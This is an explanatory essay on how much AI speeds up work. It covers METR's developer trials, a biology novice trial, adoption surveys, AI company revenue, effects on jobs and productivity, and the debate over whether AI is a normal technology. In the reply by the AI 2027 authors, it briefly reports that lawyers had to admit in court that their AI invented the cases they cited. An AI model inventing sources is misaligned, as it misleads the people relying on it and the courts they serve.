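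Discarding the other runs treats the speed-up as a known fact, but METR's 80% is a guess and its doubling is very uncertain. Suppose someone fully trusted the old model and thought METR's findings were five times as likely if the speed-up was that large as if it wasn't. Their probability of such a speed-up would rise from 4% to about 17%, not to 100%. Lifland and colleagues no longer trust the old model, which is a good answer to part of this objection. They looked for what had gone wrong with it but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

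METR would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the change, its contribution is a speed-up of 1.24 at the low end of that range and 2.6 at the high end. Ord's estimate of 1.4 would give 1.32, just above the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. Greenblatt, however, takes METR's higher figure seriously. He now says he was badly wrong, and considers the assessment a big reason to expect superintelligence within one to two years.

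Naam's criticism applies to the forecast even if METR is right about Anthropic. If the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with a 50% success rate kept doubling every four months from its October 2026 level, it would reach about 30 hours by the end of 2027, less than a working week. A company with such agents would still need people for most long projects. For the forecast to come true, agents must improve much faster than that, or companies must find ways to split months of research into tasks of a day or two. The group expects agents to improve faster, because each improvement in AI would speed up the next.

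The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September, while METR was still reviewing his company's data.

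## Experiments on whether AI speeds up people's work

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 relies partly on what employees of AI companies say about their own productivity. People can misjudge this badly, and in one experiment they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

A randomised trial tests whether AI speeds up work by letting chance decide who uses it, or on which tasks. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is less reliable, because the keenest users may already have been the fastest programmers. Comparing tasks within one person's working week is also less reliable, because people use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that laboratory trials are better at isolating the effect of AI, while trials in real workplaces show more about ordinary work.

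In an early laboratory trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as fast as possible. Those with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. But few programmers spend their days writing small programs from scratch, and the model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

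METR tested AI on more realistic work between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

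Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

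METR had the developers define their tasks before the coin toss because AI can make output look larger than it is. Some earlier workplace studies counted lines of code or submitted changes. Both counts can rise when AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task | A two-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1 hour 13 minutes |
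| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 2 hours 23 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could be tiny, but a speed-up as large as the developers reported is very unlikely. The developers misjudged how much AI was helping, even though their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6.

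The slowdown is odd because the developers could ignore AI even when they were allowed to use it. If they had known when it would help, they should have lost very little time. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time giving AI instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and AI was unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up. Some developers also said using AI took less effort, so they may have traded some speed for easier work, but the evidence on this was unclear.

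These explanations make it hard to apply the 19% figure to other settings. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code could gain a lot from the same tools. The trial is much better evidence for a different claim, that a model can do well on a benchmark without saving an expert any time. In preliminary tests on some of these projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often produce the core of a solution, but it typically left out important documentation or tests. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would not detect these gaps, but a developer would have to fill them before the project accepted the work.

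### The follow-up trial and its missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including coding agents that can carry out a task with little supervision. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and they now took 18% less time with AI. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, a 1.04-fold speed-up, which is the same as Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for present uplift.

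Both results are consistent with no effect. The interval for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and for the new ones from 15% less to 9% more. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster also doesn't compare the same group of developers, because six of the original ones didn't return.

METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI.

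Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no saving.

The refusals may reflect lower pay as well as AI's value, because METR had also cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Another problem was that some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Those who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

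METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models "cause material acceleration", but the full account calls the data only very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured large speed-ups, it estimated a speed-up of 20%, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole. But no reanalysis can measure the speed-up for people who never signed up, and they may have gained the most.

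### Novices in a biology laboratory

The developers METR studied were experts on their own projects, so AI had less to add. Novices might gain more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this between June and August 2025 on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

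Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the first group would have given it the higher rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing, so it can't show that the models were useless.

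Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. Of the people with language models, 69% managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also did so about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, that group was ahead on 21 of them.

A later statistical model pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, a range from moderate harm to a large benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

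The models scored well on written biology tests, and leading models beat experts on some. In the laboratory, they gave useful instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong when participants tried to assemble DNA. Novices often couldn't spot these mistakes, though an expert might have. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

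The participants' opinions moved in a different direction from those of the developers in METR's study. Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. So using AI doesn't always make people overrate it. Laboratory work may have made failure easier to see, because participants could tell when their cells had died, even if the instructions had seemed good.

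Forecasters overestimated AI's usefulness in both trials. In a companion survey to the biology trial, subject experts and superforecasters expected 27% of people with AI models to finish, and 12% of people without them. The idea that people overestimate AI's practical effects has better support in these forecasts than in the selectively remembered cases of radiologists and driverless cars. Still, the biology forecasters were also too optimistic about the group without AI, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the laboratory work was.

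### Trials in workplaces and firms

Ni, Wang and colleagues ran a much larger trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). They randomly gave some of 5,940 fairly new customer service workers an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The trial ran for four weeks in January and February 2024, so the models it used are now very old. Earlier studies had found that AI helped people resolve more customer problems per hour and write better and faster, with the largest gains for less skilled workers.

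Workers with the assistant identified problems 8.2% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. The average chat lasted nearly eight minutes, and identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of that, so even identifying it instantly would have saved less than 8% of the time. Much of the remaining time went to tasks such as getting approval from sellers. The workers also used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats.

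On average, customer ratings rose slightly, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The lowest-rated workers benefited most, while customers of the best-rated fifth became less satisfied and came back more often. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these top workers divided their attention between several chats at once.

AI also helped weaker performers more in an online experiment with 1,174 adults. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave them a business problem to solve and found that AI improved everyone's performance but helped less educated people more, which narrowed the gap between education levels. When the participants then worked without AI, education still affected how well they did.

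Firms may gain much more from AI if they change how they work. Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) reports a trial with 515 fast-growing startups. All the firms received access to leading models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A random group also saw case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice.

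The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Most of the revenue gain came from the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm gained much less than the average. The trial showed that two firms with the same models can get very different results, though it didn't compare firms with and without AI. This gives pessimists a reason to expect delays even after a model is capable enough. The trial also suggests that information alone can shorten the delay, at least in startups with few established routines to change.

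### Felt and measured speed-ups

Technical workers report much larger gains than METR's trials have measured. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 of them, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold in value, depending on how METR worded the question.

Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, far more than the 18% saving among METR's returning developers. Some of the difference comes from what each method counts. Suppose someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the person worked 3.9 times as fast, but the gain in value is close to zero if nobody needed the website.

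The survey also covered newer models, and its sample was less typical. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

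METR (2026) analysed coding records and produced figures as striking as the survey's. It estimated that the tasks seven of its technical staff did with the coding agent Claude Code would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. The analysis had no randomised comparison, and its author considers the result a soft upper limit and the true productivity gain substantially lower.

The first METR trial gives a rough idea of how much people might overestimate AI's effect on their work. The developers in it thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If survey respondents did the same, a reported threefold speed-up would be twofold, and a reported twofold gain in value would be about 1.3-fold. Nobody knows whether that factor still applies, and the twelvefold average in Anthropic's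 informal staff polls may need a different correction.

Survey respondents also expected their gains to grow fairly slowly. On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. The part above normal productivity would therefore grow by half in a year, from 1 to 1.5. Kokotajlo assumes that the gain in coding speed doubles every five months, which would multiply it by more than five in a year. The two measures differ, and workers may be poor forecasters of AI, but few of these respondents seem to expect the rapid acceleration that some AI company staff do.

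New trials could narrow this disagreement, but they take long enough that models improve a lot in the meantime. METR's estimate of models' time horizon grew 18-fold between o1, released shortly before the first trial, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month METR reported its follow-up. The slowdown measured in the early 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence of how much current models can help programmers.

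METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that developers have less reason to hold tasks back. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would remove any reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer enthusiastic AI users might agree to take part.

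## How quickly firms and workers are taking AI up

Randomised trials measure how AI affects the people who take part, but not how many others use it or how much. About a quarter of American firms told the Census Bureau in autumn 2026 that they had used AI in the past two weeks. In other surveys from the same year, nearly nine in ten firms reported using it. Most of the difference comes from who answered and what counted as use.

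### The Census Bureau's changing question

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17%.

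Almost none of that jump was new adoption. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that among European firms using AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and only 21% for production. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* explains that a government shutdown also stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, just before the wording changed. A chart that joins the figures from before and after the change therefore overstates how fast adoption grew.

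Under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is about eight percentage points a year. Poleg estimates in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that the old series rose by 1.2 points a year until August 2024 and 4.4 points a year afterwards, though he picked the turning point from the data. The larger yearly gain under the broader question doesn't show that growth sped up again, because that question starts from a higher level, so each point is a smaller proportional increase. In proportion, use grew by roughly 60% a year under the old question and has grown by roughly 50% a year under the new one.

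Adoption seemed to stall in late 2025 but later rose. In the same survey, use at firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14% to 12% by late 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported other signs of a stall, including a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates that use at these large firms, now measured with the broader question, rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

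Firms have predicted their own AI use quite well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share had adopted it, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Just over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the June surveys found that between 20.6% and 21.7% did. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI six months later. By November 25% were using it, so the later predictions were, if anything, a little low. Six months is a short horizon, but these surveys give no sign that ordinary businesses are exaggerating their plans.

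The series broke again in October 2026, when an executive order made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has established whether the new name caused the confusion. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

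### Firms, workers and hours

The financial technology company Ramp tracks AI adoption through its business customers' purchases. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that this misses free tools and AI features built into other software, and doesn't show how heavily customers use what they buy. The pollster Gallup surveys employees. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian report, gives Gallup's latest figure and the result of a survey of nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of former participants in the bank's training programme for small businesses.

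| Who or what was counted | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US employers using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 25% |
| The same, firms with at least 250 employees | October 2026 | about 41% |
| Ramp's business customers paying for AI | September 2026 | over 50% |
| US employees using AI at work | May 2026 | 52% |
| Firms using AI, according to their executives | survey revised October 2026 | 78% |
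| Former participants in the Goldman Sachs programme using AI | August 2026 | 86% |

A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank, so it can understate how many people work at firms that use AI. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, a Census working paper put adoption at 18% of firms in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when it weighted each firm by its number of employees. Many employees at the firms that use AI may never use it themselves, and some people at firms that answered no probably use it without telling anyone.

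Measured adoption also depends on how the question is asked. European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask about each, which reminds managers of tools such as transcription software. Based on the European pattern, economists at the St. Louis Fed predicted that a broad question would show 34% of US firms using AI. The Census Bureau, which asks a single question, found half that. The economists suspect that the Bureau's question still misses a good deal of use.

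Counts of users are even less useful for measuring how intensively people use AI. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, but a person who asked for one recipe counted the same as one who worked with it all day. Among small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Hours of use are closer to what an economist needs. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries how long they used AI each week. The average was 1.5 hours. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds that 28% never used it and another 41% used it for an hour at most. If AI doubled what an executive got done in those 1.5 hours, a 40-hour week would produce less than 4% more. A programmer who runs coding agents all day could gain far more, so the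 average for executives is a poor guide to the heaviest users. But the low average does explain how most firms can use AI while very few notice a difference.

More large companies report that they are scaling AI agents, which means moving them beyond trials. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisations were doing this in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents reported that AI had a positive effect on earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the year before.

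That 37% is a judgement by managers, who can't know what their company would have earned without AI. They may credit AI for profits that came from a good year, or fail to notice a loss that it prevented. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 68% of small businesses that used AI frequently increased their revenue in 2025, compared with 37% of those that used it rarely or never. PYMNTS acknowledges that this doesn't establish that AI caused the growth. A growing business has more money for new tools and more work to use them for.

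### What AI companies' revenue shows

Measuring adoption by revenue avoids the problem of survey wording. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

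Some of that acceleration came from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year has 90% of the revenue and one growing tenfold has the rest, the total grows about 4.2-fold a year. Once their revenues are equal, it grows almost 6.8-fold, even though neither company has sped up. But Anthropic also sped up, roughly tripling its revenue in the first three months of 2026. Todd doubted it could sustain that pace because there weren't enough chips.

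More recent figures come from press reports citing unnamed sources. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. Together they would total about $135 billion, more than four times the combined figure for those two companies and xAI at the end of 2025.

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, calls this growth arguably the most direct evidence that AI will become a large part of the economy within a decade. He accepts that investors can get carried away, but finds it odd to assume that people who use AI every day are wrong about its value. He thinks human-level AI could be very far off only if revenue growth slowed dramatically, and that the burden of proof is on people who expect such a slowdown. In a reply, Yarrow Bouchard argues that the growth is equally compatible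 with an investment bubble, or with narrow uses that make money without leading to AGI. She also objects that a trend is no guide to the future unless we know what causes it.

The two arguments are partly about different claims. Revenue is good evidence that customers expect AI to be worth its price, and better evidence if they keep paying after a year of use. But a firm that gains nothing from an AI system adds as much to OpenAI's revenue as one that pays the same amount and doubles its output. McKinsey's survey responses suggest that many buyers have yet to see a return.

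Spending on infrastructure is running further ahead of revenue. Mint cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan Chase that AI needs to earn about $650 billion a year to justify the $5 trillion that big technology companies will spend on it by 2030. Revenue was then about $50 billion. If the press reports are right, two companies now earn about a fifth of the target between them, and would reach it in about 17 months if their revenue tripled each year. Growth usually slows well before that. Another reader replying to Schubert quotes data on fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. On that pattern, a company that was tripling its revenue each year would grow by only 50% to 89% a year after two doublings. AI companies have so far not followed this pattern. The claim that demand for AI was flimsy now looks wrong, but companies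 could still build more data centres than they need to meet that demand.

### From code to software that people use

Software is the best place to look for a return from AI, because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records of their work. A study that tracked 802 developers found that the number of code changes they authored about doubled. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in releases, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

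If the largest increase in coding applied to the same projects as the increase in releases, a project that used to make 100 code changes for every ten releases would now make 280 for every 13. Each release would contain more than twice as many changes. Some of those may be improvements that users will notice, but others may be fragments of what used to be a single change, or corrections to code that AI got wrong.

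Before anyone can use new code, people also have to check it, test it with the rest of the program and decide that it is ready. In a survey by Fullstory, which sells website analytics software, 80% of the professionals who responded said AI had increased the time they spent on review. Similar delays occur outside software. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 81% of business leaders said AI had made decisions and execution faster, but only 15% had extensively redesigned jobs around it. At some of these companies, employees finish their work sooner but still go through the same approvals as before.

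Some of the time that AI saves doesn't become output. According to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 59% of small-business workers who use AI put the time it saves into more or better work, 28% use it to avoid overtime and 23% take breaks or do personal tasks (they could choose more than one answer). Going home on time benefits workers but doesn't show up in the company's sales figures.

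At the last step, more software competes for the same people's attention. If every developer releases 30% more apps and nobody spends more time on their phone, the average app gets fewer downloads. First-time downloads are also an incomplete measure of value, because they leave out fixes that help existing users and software that companies build for their own use. In-house software may be growing quickly. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools.

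These records show where work accumulates better than they show how much of it AI caused. A developer's count of code changes can rise after they start using AI because they joined a busier project. Comparing AI users with similar developers who don't use it helps, provided the two groups' output would have changed in the same way without AI. Even then, code changes vary in value, so a doubling in their number is compatible with the much smaller time savings METR measured.

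### Jobs and young workers

Most firms report that AI hasn't changed how many people they employ. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, with many more firms using AI, the shares were 2.3% and 2.0%. More than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% rise.

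ITPro's *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent* reports a very different answer. The British Standards Institution surveyed 1,287 business leaders in nine countries, and 54% said AI was helping to reduce headcount, while 49% said it had already reduced entry-level opportunities. A leader can agree that AI is "helping" even if a planned cut would have gone ahead without it, so this doesn't mean that half of companies have shrunk because of AI. But the Census question may also miss some of AI's effect, because a firm that leaves one post unfilled may well report no change in total employment. PYMNTS found that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off.

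If firms are hiring fewer people because of AI, young workers should be affected first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found signs of this in payroll records. In 2025 they reported that, since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers.

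A gap that large may not show up in surveys of firms. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 2% of all employees, a 19% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by less than 0.4%, even if nobody else took the work. The Stanford data are therefore much better for detecting an early effect on one group, and the Census data for ruling out a large effect on everyone.

The Stanford comparison has its own weakness, because jobs that are more exposed to AI also differ from other jobs in other ways. One such difference, remote work, might explain the gap. Jobs done entirely on a computer are easy for AI to help with and also easy to do from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the job. That would reduce junior hiring in the same occupations even without AI. A useful test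 would compare office and remote jobs that are equally exposed to AI. If young people lost ground only in the remote jobs, AI would be a less likely cause.

### National productivity

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked at businesses outside farming, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Output rose by 3.7% while hours barely changed, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). An optimist could attribute this growth to the long-awaited effect of AI.

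The change over a full year is much less striking. Productivity was 2.1% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2% a year on average since late 2019, so the past year was ordinary by recent standards. That is higher than the 1.5% average for 2007–2019, but the period since late 2019 includes the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT existed.

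Quarterly figures are also unreliable. The Bureau first put second-quarter growth at 1.4% and later revised it to 2.1%. That 0.7-point revision is as large as the difference between average growth since 2019 and average growth in the period before it.

The executives in the October version of the international survey thought AI had raised their firms' yearly productivity growth by 0.2% over the past three years. An effect that small wouldn't show up in the national data. If AI were adding a percentage point a year, growth over the past year would have been close to 3%, unless something else had slowed it by almost as much. The data count against a large economy-wide effect by late 2026, but can't distinguish a small effect from none. To tell those apart, economists need to compare industries or firms that took up AI at different times, and check that their productivity had been growing at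 similar rates beforehand.

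## Economic arguments about how fast AI will spread

A small effect on national productivity by late 2026 is weak evidence about how fast AI will spread, because people on both sides of the argument expected one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think it will transform the economy over decades, so the early years should look ordinary. AI 2027 predicts that the change will start inside AI companies and reach most workplaces later. The two sides disagree about why earlier technologies spread slowly and whether those reasons apply to AI.

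### The normal-technology thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call a technology normal if it changes the economy only as fast as people and institutions find ways to use it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a normal technology need not be minor.

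*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations then change their structure and rules to benefit from them. In the slides' example of programming, language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who create simple apps with it are early adopters. At the last stage, software might be tailored to each person.

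Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a better model directly speeds up only the first. Companies need to know a trade well to build a useful product for it, and people change their habits slowly. Changes that need many organisations to agree are the hardest to predict. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

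Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their evidence before disputing it. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models are harder to check in advance. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

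Caution can also slow improvement. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. But driverless cars have to learn partly on real roads. Their developers can move to harder conditions only when the cars are safe enough, a process that took more than two decades.

### Electricity in American factories

Economists often illustrate slow adoption with the electric motor, whose spread the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his generating station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach about half until around 1920.

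In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried power from them to each machine. Onedio's *Yeni Motor, Eski Fabrika*, a Turkish article that retells David's account, explains that most factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else. The machines still had to stand close to the shafts, in crowded buildings several storeys high. Later, factories gave each machine its own small motor. They could then move into bright single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work required.

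Most of the benefit came in the 1920s, when manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster. David found that the spread of these smaller motors statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* puts nearly 40 years between Edison's first station and a visible effect on productivity.

Factory owners had good reason to wait, because a building designed for steam power might last for decades and replacing it early would have wasted money. Fast-growing industries that needed new factories anyway could adopt the new layout sooner. Some of the 40 years therefore reflects how long buildings last, which matters much less for software that runs on computers a firm already owns.

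The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison for AI, but that other periods deserve equal weight. He points out that the great productivity boom after the Second World War didn't depend on radical new technologies, while the boom from information technology faded disappointingly early. So even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the history of electricity can't show how large the eventual gain will be.

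### The reply from the AI 2027 authors

In a reply that Scott Alexander helped write, the AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it can use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT and ask whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Some lawyers have had to admit in court that their AI invented the cases they cited.

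Alexander and his co-authors think this happened because language models are general and in some ways resemble people. A lawyer can consult one much as they would a paralegal, without learning statistics or rebuilding the firm's computer system. The argument would apply even more strongly to an AI that could do a remote employee's whole job. Firms already give new employees an email account, a manager and a list of tasks, and could do the same for the AI.

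More importantly, they argue that the scenario in AI 2027 depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI quickly, rather than hospitals or factories. AI companies are skilled users and face little regulation, so they can put a new model to work on their own research almost at once. If that research produces a far more capable AI, it might help remove the remaining barriers elsewhere. They accept that industry has more barriers, especially if it needs robots and refitted factories, but they don't think these are insurmountable.

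The examples of doctors and lawyers show that people will use AI for serious work without formal approval, but they are weaker evidence that such use changes a profession. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still sees the patient and signs the prescription, and may not finish any earlier.

### Counting users and counting hours

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of these points in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after their essay. They mainly object that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but the effect on the economy depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

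A survey by the American Medical Association, for example, also found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is hard to reconcile with the 76% in the other study unless the two measured very different things. Doctors also remain legally liable for their mistakes, which gives them a reason to check AI's answers.

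Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. They reasonably treat this as evidence that products matter as well as models. But it can also support the case that AI will spread quickly, because it shows that a single design change can remove a barrier for a huge number of people at once.

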